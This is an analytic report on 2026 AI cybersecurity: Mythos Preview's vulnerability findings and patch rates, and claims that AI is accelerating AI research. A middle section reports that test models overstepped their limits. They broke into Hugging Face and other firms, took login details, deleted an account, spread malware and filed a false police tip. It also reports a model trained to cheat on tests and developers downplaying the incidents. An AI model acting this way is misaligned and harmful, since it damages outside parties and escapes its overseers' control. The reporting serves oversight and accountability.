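Most of the public evidence concerns open-source software, whose code anyone can read and whose maintainers are often volunteers. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 such projects itself and reported on 22 May that Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical, the top two severity levels. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic's own staff, had assessed 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real and 1,094 (62.4%) to be both real and high or critical.

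Anthropic applied that 62.4% rate to all 6,202 findings, which gives about 3,870, and reported the result as nearly 3,900. The projection assumes that the unreviewed findings are as likely to be serious as the reviewed ones. If none of the 4,450 unreviewed findings were serious, the total would stay at 1,094, and if all of them were, it would be 5,544. Reaching 2,000 would take 906 more, or about one in five of the unreviewed findings, so "thousands" could be right even if serious flaws are much less common among them than in the reviewed sample.

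They are probably somewhat worse. In the April sample, contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating 89% of the time. In May, only 69% of the real flaws kept a rating of high or critical, though that is an easier test than exact agreement. Findings rated high or critical also made up roughly nine in ten of those reviewed, but only 27% of everything the model had flagged. The 90.6% is therefore weak evidence about the 16,817 findings rated medium or low. Echo, a software supply chain company, gave a similar warning in Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human*.

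### How the severity ratings held up

Echo also compared the model's ratings with later ones from maintainers and independent scorers. It used the 27 published flaws that had a CVE, an entry in the standard public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

| Severity | Mythos Preview's rating | Later rating |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 8 | 1 |
| High | 15 | 16 |
| Medium | 4 | 8 |
| Low | 0 | 2 |

The ratings differed for 14 of the 27 flaws, and the model had rated 13 of those too high. For example, it gave a critical rating to a flaw in Temporal Server, a program for running automated workflows. Temporal's maintainers rated the flaw low because an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential. A model reading source code can easily miss conditions like that, which depend on how people install and run the software.

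Even so, 17 of the 27 flaws were still rated high or critical after review. Echo's sample gives much weaker support to a different claim from April, the projection by Anthropic's researchers of more than a thousand further critical flaws. Only one of the eight flaws first rated critical in the sample kept that rating, though eight is too few for a reliable rate.

A larger comparison had a similar result. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Patrick Garrity (2026) of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, looked at findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude put 91.5% of them in the top two levels, while the maintainers put 51.3% there.

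The worst results came from curl, the heavily checked file-transfer program. Only one of Mythos Preview's five findings there was a security flaw, and it was minor. According to Garrity, three of the others were false positives and one was a bug with no effect on security. In October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that sends findings, without human review, to maintainers who sign up. curl received 45 reports, according to Infosecurity Magazine. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives the outcome for the 34 that curl had published: 19 were not vulnerabilities, six (24% of the 25 decided) were real but of low severity, and nine were awaiting a decision.

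VulnCheck cited this result as a reason to doubt Anthropic's true-positive rate, which had risen to 94.2% by November. But that rate covers only findings that outside firms reviewed, and the curl reports hadn't gone through that review. The rate also counts real bugs that a maintainer won't fix because they fall outside what the project tries to defend against, so Anthropic might count some of the reports curl rejected as true positives. The curl reports are better evidence of what maintainers receive when nobody filters the model's output, at least in a project where the easily found flaws have already been fixed.

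### VulnCheck's count of 217 fixes

Anthropic runs a public dashboard of its open-source findings. It includes a ledger of cryptographic hashes, like those from April, for the findings Anthropic has reported or plans to report. On 2 November Anthropic (2026) gave these totals, which cover all severities and several Claude models:

| Stage | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by a model | 37,966 | |
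| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 | 17% of those flagged |
| Judged real | 6,009 | 94% of those reviewed |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | 13% of those flagged |
| Patched | 629 | 12% of those reported |

A week later, VulnCheck compared the 37,966 findings with 217 fixes, a rate of 0.57%, and wrote that this looked like a "staggering failure". It took the 217 from the ledger, which listed 7,349 findings, including 1,654 marked as duplicates and 419 as withdrawn. Most of the rest were awaiting a fix, and the public can see little more than a hash and a severity rating for those.

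Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, an article on the German website KIberblick, checked VulnCheck's figures against the dashboard. The individual numbers were right, but only 217 of the 629 flaws the dashboard counted as patched had the status "fixed" in the ledger. VulnCheck also reported 15 new fixes since September, while the dashboard's count rose by 208 over the same period, from 421 to 629. Garrity had noticed the mismatch in September and suspected that Anthropic was maintaining the ledger carelessly, which may be true, but he still based the November headline on the lower number.

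The choice of denominator matters even more. Maintainers can't fix flaws they haven't been told about, and Anthropic had reported only 13% of what its models had flagged. Of the reported flaws, 12% had been patched, which is still low but more than 20 times VulnCheck's figure.

VulnCheck also misread the jump in duplicates, from two in September to more than 1,600, as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), a duplicate in the ledger is a flaw that Anthropic had listed twice, while a flaw already known to others counts as withdrawn. The duplicates are still a problem for Anthropic, because if 23% of the ledger's entries were repeats, the 37,966 findings probably include many repeats too.

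Combining these corrections gives a rough test of the April claim. If 90.6% of the 6,202 findings rated high or critical in May are real, 56% of those are serious by maintainers' standards (51.3 divided by 91.5), and 23% of the serious ones are duplicates, about 2,400 remain. Each rate comes from a different and unrepresentative sample, so the true number could be well above or below that. But the claim of thousands of serious flaws is probably right, though by a smaller margin than Anthropic's projection suggested.

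News reports added errors. Infosecurity Magazine wrote that 4,866 of 5,276 valid ledger entries, or almost 13%, had gone to maintainers, but 4,866 is 92% of 5,276. It also put the 217 fixes at less than 0.5% of all findings. In May The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos found 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in one month* compared 97 patches with more than 10,000 severe flaws in open-source projects, but the 10,000 came mainly from Glasswing's partners, which were checking their own software. The 97 patches came from the open-source scan, in which Anthropic had by then reported 1,596 flaws of all severities, according to the dashboard text that Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, copied to a security mailing list. Maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 flaws rated high or critical, or 14%.

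### Why so few fixes

A low rate of fixes could mean that the flaws hardly matter, that maintainers are overworked, or that many fixes go uncounted. Some evidence supports each explanation.

The severity ratings and the curl results suggest that a good part of the findings were minor. VulnCheck adds that hackers are known to have exploited two of the 442 CVEs it attributes to Anthropic, or 0.45%. One of the two is a critical flaw in the publishing software Ghost that lets anyone read a site's database. The 0.45% rate is low only if hackers exploit a larger share of the year's other 93,000 or so CVEs. Defenders also search for flaws to fix them before anyone exploits them.

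The evidence that maintainers are overworked is stronger. In May Anthropic wrote that a severe flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers had asked it to slow down. Since 26 October curl has required people to post low- and medium-severity reports publicly, because it was getting so many. Anthropic's reviewers are a bottleneck too. By November they had confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 reports had gone to maintainers after review. Another 3,225, or 63% of the total, had gone out without one, although Anthropic's disclosure policy says that a human researcher has generally confirmed a finding before the company reports it. Projects had asked for unreviewed reports, according to Cornelißen, but they then have to review them themselves.

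Cornelißen runs a much smaller AI-assisted search in which every finding is checked before it is reported. Maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws it has reported in 15 projects. Running the search gives Cornelißen an interest in the argument, just as VulnCheck's business gives it one, but the result suggests that maintainers do fix flaws when the reports are few and carefully checked.

The count also omits many fixes. Some maintainers patch flaws without announcing them, and the ledger excludes fixes that Glasswing's partners make in their own products. Mozilla alone fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than all the fixes marked in the ledger.

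In October Anthropic reported that the partners had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their own systems between April and July, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). Anthropic had found another 5,500 in open-source software, and more than 33,000 of the combined total, about a quarter, were rated high or critical. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* adds that the data came from 33 organizations and that over 9,300 patches had been released so far. If each patch fixed one flaw, that is about 7% of the total, compared with the 12% of reported flaws that open-source maintainers had patched by November. Well-staffed companies were therefore falling behind as well as volunteers.

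CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. By June, Glasswing had grown to about 200 organizations, six times the number that supplied data. The estimate is plausible only if the partners that supplied no data found nearly as much as those that did, but partners with the most to report may have been the most likely to respond.

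### Inside Microsoft

The most revealing evidence about a partner is a recording of an internal Microsoft meeting in mid-May, which ProPublica viewed. An engineer asked whether Mythos had lived up to the hype, and a manager said yes. In April alone, the model had found 90 critical and 141 important bugs in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents. Microsoft had found hundreds more at those two levels in other products, and most were still unpatched. Another manager, Hans Andersen, called the bugs "not profound and exotic" but real, and said many were exploitable.

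These remarks deserve more weight than a partner's quote in a press release, because the engineers were talking to each other and had to do the work. Microsoft also used its own severity ratings. The recording doesn't show how many of the bugs older tools or cheaper models would have found with the same effort, so it is better evidence that the flaws exist than that only Mythos could find them.

Microsoft's public record fits the account. The company released patches for more than 200 bugs in June, which experts called a record, and for more than 600 on 14 July. Only seven of the July bugs had a low or moderate rating, and hackers were already exploiting one of those. The monthly totals don't separate the bugs Mythos found from the rest.

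Microsoft was putting off fixing about 300 moderate SharePoint bugs. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the US National Security Agency who now advises Anthropic, told ProPublica that this could be a mistake, because an attacker can combine four low-level flaws into one severe attack. Mythos Preview had combined flaws in this way in Linux, although not every minor flaw is useful in such an attack.

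### Whether the attacks came

Andersen told the engineers at the May meeting that Microsoft was treating 31 May as the date by which the rest of the world would have caught up. In late June the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that defenders had only months left. When ProPublica published its account, it was still unclear whether hackers had exploited any particular bug Mythos had found.

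Attacks did increase in the autumn. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that on 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre described "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, about eight times the daily rate in the spring, when it received fewer than 200 a month. Many of the October breaches are thought to involve AI. Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026) reports that on 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure sectors worldwide since at least October.

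Anthropic had predicted more frequent attacks, and on this evidence they came within eight months. The NCSC's explanation of the causes fits the April warning less well. It attributed the rise to attackers who combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. It described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new in kind, and said good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. That suggests most attackers got in through known weaknesses, such as missing updates, and did not need the kind of undiscovered flaw that Mythos had become famous for finding. The FBI's term "AI-enabled" covers any model that helps an attacker.

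The rise therefore supports the general forecast that AI would make hacking cheaper, but it gives weaker support to the specific fear that a model like Mythos would let criminals break into well-maintained systems through unknown flaws. Restricting Mythos Preview could only keep a stronger tool from attackers while defenders used it. It could not have stopped attackers from using cheap open models.

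### Telling prevention from a false alarm

Suppose a model finds 100 serious flaws in a widely used program, and the program's maker fixes them all within two months. Nobody then attacks through those flaws, but the absence of attacks cannot show whether the warning was justified. Criminals might otherwise have found and used ten of the flaws that year, in which case the search prevented those attacks, or they might never have found any, in which case the warning was a false alarm.

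One way to judge whether attackers could find the flaws Anthropic found is to measure how often other people discover them independently. If another team found 30 out of 100 without access to Anthropic's results, attackers with similar skills and tools could probably find some too. There are scattered examples of such rediscoveries. By September, maintainers had patched 18 of the flaws in the ledger before Anthropic reported them, and VulnCheck describes an OpenSSL flaw that the security company AISLE had found and helped fix first. Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) reports that Anthropic now sees more of these rediscoveries. Partly for this reason, from January 2027 Anthropic will publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them instead of 90. A published rediscovery rate, broken down by the kind of model the other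 finders used, would show how much of a head start the defenders had.

Another useful comparison is with organizations that install patches late. Once a patch is public, attackers can study it to work out the flaw, then exploit it on machines that haven't been updated. If they break into many of those machines, the patch probably protected everyone who installed it in time, but if they leave them alone, the flaw was probably of little use to them.

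Glasswing's expansion could also help show whether early access prevents break-ins. About 50 organizations got access in April and about 150 more in June. Suppose that between those dates hackers used software flaws to break into 2% of the early group and 10% of similar organizations that were still waiting. That would be good evidence of prevention, while 2% in both groups would suggest that early access had made little difference so far. Finding comparable groups is difficult because Anthropic chose the first partners for the importance of their software, and hackers probably attack them more often. Two months is also a short time to see many break-ins.

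All of these comparisons require better records of successful attacks than the public now has. For each break-in, investigators would need to record whether the attacker used a previously unknown flaw, a known flaw that already had a patch, or something simpler such as a stolen password, and, if they can tell, which AI model was involved. Mythos's defenders and critics could then check whether attackers were turning to newly discovered flaws, and whether the software that Glasswing's partners had searched was resisting attacks better than other software.

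## Models that entered outside systems during tests: what was reported and when

Developers' own models carried out some of the best-documented AI break-ins of 2026. In July OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic and Google later acknowledged that their models had also entered other organizations' systems during tests, and in October Anthropic reported milder misbehaviour on real websites. The companies often had to report these failures to people who had not noticed them.

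### From the event to the announcement

| Case (2026) | Event | Developer learns of it | Affected parties told | Authorities told | Developer's announcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11 July | No date in its July post | Hugging Face had already noticed | Not mentioned in that post | 21 July |
| Anthropic: three organizations | From April | 24 July | 27 July (two of three reached) | Not mentioned in its July post | 30 July |
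| Google: three companies | May | Late July | No date given | No date given | 18 September |
| Anthropic: false police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | White House, 9 October | 9 October |

*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* gives the date of the first break-in. Hugging Face announced it on 16 July without naming a culprit, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had also noticed the activity, but that Hugging Face had already stopped the intruder and begun investigating by the time the two teams spoke. The public would therefore have known about the break-in without OpenAI's disclosure, though perhaps not whose models were responsible.

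OpenAI named one of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, and said it had reduced the models' refusals for the test. A week later it added that the models had also got into four accounts on four other services, which it did not name. The technology company Modal Labs said that OpenAI's agent had accessed its systems, and Fortune (2026) confirmed this. OpenAI later published a technical report of more than 30 pages with a timeline.

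OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three break-ins, all during exercises built by Irregular, an Israeli security firm that tests models for several developers. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet connection, but by mistake they did. The two affected organizations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed anything. On 9 September Anthropic disclosed a fourth break-in, from January, that its first search had missed.

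Google's incidents also happened in Irregular's tests. Irregular says it notified the developers concerned in late July (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). Google confirmed the incidents about seven weeks later, only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about them (Origo, 2026, *Elszabadult a Google mesterséges intelligenciája, három valódi céget is feltört*). It said it had informed the three affected companies and the US federal authorities. It did not name the companies or say which Gemini model was involved, except that it was not the latest. Google seems to have published no report of its own, only a statement by Heather Adkins, a vice president of security engineering, which news outlets quoted.

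The false police tip came from a web-browsing exercise in which Anthropic asked a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to make up tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, the model filled in the tip form, writing that it recalled someone "matching the description" in the area. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* points out that the page described no suspect. Anthropic's instructions prohibited logging in and entering personal data, but not submitting forms.

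The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that the police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" the tip unacceptable. The delay was 81 days. Anthropic's monitoring failed to catch the tip for 72 days, and the company then chose to take nine more to tell the police. It was faster in July, when it notified the affected organizations three days after finding the break-ins. Google also chose to stay publicly silent for seven weeks about what it already knew.

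### What the affected parties confirmed

Hugging Face gave the strongest confirmation, because its staff had found the intrusion in their own systems before OpenAI came forward. The Philadelphia police knew nothing until Anthropic told them. *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the police then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators. Either confirmation is better than anything the public got about the 2025 espionage campaign, because no victim of that campaign spoke publicly.

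The public has only the developers' word for what happened in the other break-ins by Claude and Gemini, because the developers did not name the organizations. There are good reasons for anonymity, and some of those affected by the incidents Anthropic reported in October had asked for it, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. But anonymity makes it harder to notice when a developer's report is incomplete. In July Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.7 had taken login details from one company and gained access to several hundred rows of its data. In September it added that the model had also deleted a user's account. If Anthropic had named the company in July, a journalist could have asked the company what the report left out.

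An outside investigator can partly make up for this. METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research agreed to assess the behaviour of OpenAI's models. Anthropic signed an agreement that gives METR eight weeks, with an option to extend. Under the agreement, METR has access to transcripts (the full records of test runs) and to staff, who may share confidential information. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* notes that METR's November report on Anthropic's AI research is a separate project.

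### What an incident proves and what it leaves open

A forecast of harm, like the one about the water plants, depends on several uncertain steps. An incident shows that every step up to the observed damage has happened at least once. Before July, much of the evidence that models could carry out long attacks came from simulated networks, including AISI's, which had no defenders. Hugging Face is a real company with a security team, and OpenAI's models reached its main database. The incident also shows that a real security team could detect and stop them.

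However, the tests were unusual because the companies had switched off the safeguards that protect their public models and had told the models to break into something. In Anthropic's cases, the instructions also set no limits on where the models could look. Anthropic says its ordinary safeguards would have blocked the behaviour. The October incidents did far less damage but are more worrying in one respect, because the model sent its false tip to the police without a hacking task or an attacker to prompt it. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* reports that Anthropic's agents also filed 20 incomplete visa applications on the State Department's website.

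To find out whether the behaviour recurs, Anthropic repeatedly simulated the most serious of its break-ins, in which Claude Mythos 5 put malicious software online and 15 outside computers ran it. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%. These figures probably overstate the danger, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and whenever a model said its surroundings were fake, it was right. In a simplified copy of the Hugging Face attack, none of Anthropic's regular models attacked, but a version that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat on tests did so in 38% of runs.

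The reruns are also relevant to Google's main reassurance, that Gemini stopped each time it recognized a real company. One of Anthropic's models had stopped in the same way, but when Anthropic restarted it from just before that moment, it stopped in only about 5.5% of the reruns. Gemini may well be more reliable, but a model that stopped only half the time would still have a one-in-eight chance of stopping in all three cases.

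### Why a count of incidents is not a rate

Willison (2026) keeps a running list of these incidents on a blog. Ranking developers by their number of incidents would be misleading, because they may have run different numbers of tests. If one developer reports three break-ins in 1,000 test runs and another reports six in 100,000, the first has half as many incidents but a rate 50 times higher. OpenAI's July post and Google's statement don't give the number of runs, so nobody can calculate a rate from them.

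The rate of break-ins in Anthropic's figures depends heavily on which runs are counted. In July it reported break-ins in six of the 141,006 runs it had reviewed, or about one in 23,500. By September it had found a seventh and had searched about 481 million transcripts, which makes the rate one in 69 million. The rate fell by a factor of about 2,900 in six weeks because Anthropic had widened its search to include many tests unrelated to hacking, not because the models had become that much safer.

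The more useful denominator is the number of runs in which a model was told to attack something, had an internet connection by mistake and could not reach its goal in the intended way. Seven break-ins would be a rate of 10% if there were 70 such runs, and 0.1% if there were 7,000. The rate would apply only to those conditions, so a customer could learn little from it about the risk that Claude attacks someone while doing office work.

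The incidents are also hard to count. Four of Anthropic's seven runs hit the same company, and Anthropic counts them as one incident. OpenAI likewise treats the Hugging Face attack as one incident, though several hundred agents took part in it, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents*. The break-ins are also not independent. Meta reported a similar case in August, and OpenAI reported another. Both happened at Irregular, as did those of Anthropic and Google, so much of the apparent industry-wide pattern across these four developers goes back to one supplier's test environments.

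Finally, the number of reported incidents depends on how thoroughly people search for them. Anthropic's first search missed an incident, and a company that never searched would have none to report. Readers who judge developers by the number of incidents alone therefore reward those that don't search. Outsiders sometimes find incidents that developers miss. Infosecurity Magazine quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs as saying that roughly 18,000 messages had accumulated on a public website before independent researchers realized that AI agents were communicating there.

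### Advertising and playing down

A developer that reports a break-in by its own model also tells customers how capable the model is. OpenAI called the Hugging Face incident "unprecedented", wrote that it involved "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" and invited security teams to apply for access to its models. It also mentioned an "even more capable pre-release model", which sounds like a coming product, but explained a week later that this was a research prototype it had never intended to release. A company would be unlikely to add that to an advertisement. The disclosure also brought OpenAI questions from regulators and a lawsuit from a safety group, which the company says has no merit. OpenAI probably did not want this kind of publicity, though it clearly made some use of it.

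There is better evidence that the developers played the incidents down. OpenAI wrote in its headline that it and Hugging Face "partner to address" an incident, but left out that its own models had caused it. Anthropic wrote in July that its models' break-ins were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning that the test setup was more to blame than the model. It also listed four differences from OpenAI's incident, all in its own favour. Six weeks later it withdrew the operational-failure interpretation. It had relied on Claude's statements that everything was a simulation, but when researchers gave clearer signs that the internet was real, Mythos 5 mostly carried on. Anthropic admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed.

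Google's explanation is much like the one Anthropic gave up. Google said that Gemini had mistaken the companies' systems for part of the test, so the incidents were not a case of misalignment. Sydney Von Arx, head of the AI safety organization Nightingale Collective, criticized Google for disclosing late and for ruling out a more serious problem too quickly, according to RMF24's *Google ujawnia. Jego sztuczna inteligencja włamała się do trzech obcych systemów*. Google may be right, but it has not released the transcripts or reruns that would show it.

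Irregular also had an interest in playing down the incidents, because it was explaining its own mistake and OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are its customers. ComplexDiscovery reports that investors valued the company at $450 million in 2025. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) quotes Irregular as stressing that the incidents involved neither a "sandbox escape" (a model breaking out of a sealed test environment) nor "a sophisticated cyber action". That fits Anthropic's account, in which the connection was simply open.

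Anthropic was the most willing of the three developers to report break-ins. It published ones that the affected organizations had not noticed, and later corrected its account in a way that made it look worse. OpenAI spoke after its victim had, and Google spoke after a newspaper asked. Anthropic did much worse at detecting break-ins than at reporting them, since its January break-in went unnoticed for about seven months.

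### The European Commission's inquiries

In October the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the incidents. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* described this as the start of an investigation. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for digital technology, had also mentioned incidents at Google DeepMind and Meta, but the reported requests went only to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to KultureGeek, the Commission sent each company two requests and received their replies on 24 November. It asked how many incidents there had been, whether any had affected European companies, and how the developers had since changed their risk assessments.

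Citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission had therefore not announced a formal case or found that either company broke the law.

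It is also disputed whether the EU's AI Act covers these incidents, because the Act exempts some research before a model goes on sale. According to Punto Informatico, a Commission official said the rules don't apply during testing but do apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, and gave Hugging Face as an example.

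## Claims that AI is speeding up its own development

Developers hold nearly all of the evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research, so outsiders cannot check the claim against their own records, as a company can after a model breaks into it. In early June 2026, within a week of each other, OpenAI and Anthropic warned of AI that could largely build its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Models might then improve faster than people could test them or learn to control them.

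### The statements of June 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic define recursive self-improvement differently, so their different claims about whether it is happening could both be true. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026) reported "early signs" of it, defining it as AI accelerating AI development. By that definition, the process began when models first saved researchers time. Anthropic reserves the term for AI that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Scientific American dates to 4 June, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote that "we are not there yet" and that this outcome was not inevitable.

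Favaro and Clark described three possible futures. Progress might stall, for example because chips or electricity ran short, but they thought this unlikely. AI might do most of the work while people still chose the direction, and Favaro and Clark thought the evidence pointed to this outcome. Or AI might build its successors by itself, which they called plausible if current trends continued. They gave no dates or probabilities. They wanted the world to have the option of a pause, and expected Anthropic to join one if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Nolan (2026) covered the post for Fortune in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*. The headline used the words "urges a global pause" for Anthropic's position and omitted those conditions.

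In *Built for broad benefit*, published on 8 June, Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote that by March 2028 OpenAI "may have a significant fraction" of its research done by AI in tandem with its staff. The Decoder reported that in October 2025 OpenAI was aiming for an AI that could run research projects on its own by March 2028. Its later article, *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*, describes the new wording as a retreat. Daily Sabah, however, reported that OpenAI had predicted AI would design the next generation of AI with little human involvement by March 2028. OpenAI's original sentence is much weaker, and AI might already have been doing "a significant fraction" of the company's research in tandem with staff when it was published.

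### What the companies' figures count

| Figure (2026) | What it counts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: over 90% in September | Share of the company's code contributions that Claude wrote | How useful the code was |
| Anthropic: 26% in August | Share of research and development that Claude led under human supervision | Whether people would agree with the AI models that rated it |
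| OpenAI: 46% in October | Share of tasks of two to four hours that AI agents finished unaided | How much of all research these tasks make up |

Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) reports a figure from Anthropic's October securities filing. The figure depends on what counts as code. In June, Favaro and Clark put Claude's share at more than 80% of the lines merged into production code, while Anthropic's leaders had estimated 90% or more by including scripts and experiments. Part of the apparent rise from May to September may therefore come from a different definition. Engineers still direct and review the work, so the share of lines Claude writes doesn't measure its share of the labour.

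The 26% figure is closer to what the public wants to know. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that the share had been under 1% in February. If the models that rated the work were consistently too generous, they would have overstated the February share too, so the rise is better evidence than the 26% itself. People would have to rate a sample of the same work to show whether the figure should be 15% or 35%.

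Anthropic checked an AI judge for bias by running the same test on two sets of cases. Its researchers picked 129 moments when a colleague working with Claude had chosen a poor next step, and asked several models what they would have done instead. The judge, another copy of Claude that could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the human's 64% of the time. On 127 other moments, when the human had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The judge was evidently not just favouring AI, but the 64% figure depended on the researchers selecting moments when humans had made mistakes.

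OpenAI published its figures in two reports, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* on 6 September 2026 and *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* on 18 November. The figures cover agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps. From March to October, the agents' estimated success rate doubled from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and rose from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. These are shares of the tasks that researchers gave the agents, so they don't measure how much of OpenAI's research AI did.

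In the September report, an automated classifier judged whether tasks succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with an uncertain outcome. Suppose OpenAI did the same in November and there were 30 uncertain tasks for every 100 with a clear outcome. If all 30 had failed, the success rate would be 46 out of 130, or 35%, instead of 46%. Automated checks can also be too lenient. METR's *Notes* summarize a study from March in which the maintainers of software projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a benchmark's tests.

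OpenAI also warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Such a change could greatly affect the average success rate, because agents succeeded on 79% of tasks monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks writing code to run finished models. If researchers delegated equal numbers of the two, the average would be 52%. If they switched to three monitoring tasks for every coding task, it would rise to about 66% without any improvement in the agents.

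### How a bottleneck limits the speedup

Suppose a research team needs 20 working days to test one idea for improving a model. It spends 10 days writing code, 4 planning the experiment and interpreting the results, and 6 waiting for a training run. An AI then makes the coding eight times faster. The coding takes 1.25 days and the whole test 11.25, so the team tests ideas 1.8 times as fast. Even if the coding took no time at all, each test would still take 10 days, and the team could only double its speed. (It could start on another idea while it waits, but that idea would need computing power too.)

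Suppose the AI also writes 4.5 times as many lines for each idea, because its code is wordier and includes tools that nobody would have written by hand. The team could then truthfully announce that AI completes all its coding tasks and that its daily code output has grown eightfold, although it tests ideas only 1.8 times as fast. The model's progress might speed up by even less if the extra ideas are worse than those the team would have tried anyway.

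Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Favaro and Clark cite it because human code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic. They reported that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter as in 2024, but acknowledged that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. In September, OpenAI's researchers were each running a record number of experiments, but this is similarly hard to interpret because the company's computing power had also grown.

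Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated how much research Anthropic's eightfold increase in code implied. He assumed that researchers had spent half their time coding before AI, and used a standard economic formula in which output equals code^0.5 × other work^0.5. If only the code grows eightfold, each researcher's output grows by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. This result hardly changes if other work is a better or worse substitute for code. The estimate falls to around 2 if AI's code is 1.83 times as wordy, a rough figure from an earlier trial. Research also depends on computing power, so Kwa applies an adjustment from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt and estimates that overall research speeds up by a factor of 2.8^0.55, or about 1.8. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

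### METR's measurement inside Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October, METR examined Anthropic's internal data, including results from unreleased models, and interviewed staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. An index of benchmark scores gave a factor of 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. On its central estimate, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the earlier pace.

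METR's findings are much better evidence than Anthropic's own counts of code. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from developers, though they give it access to models. METR also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report from August "understates" the acceleration. Outsiders could hardly have found this out on their own. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the scores of released models could also fit a single jump at Mythos with no change in the underlying rate.

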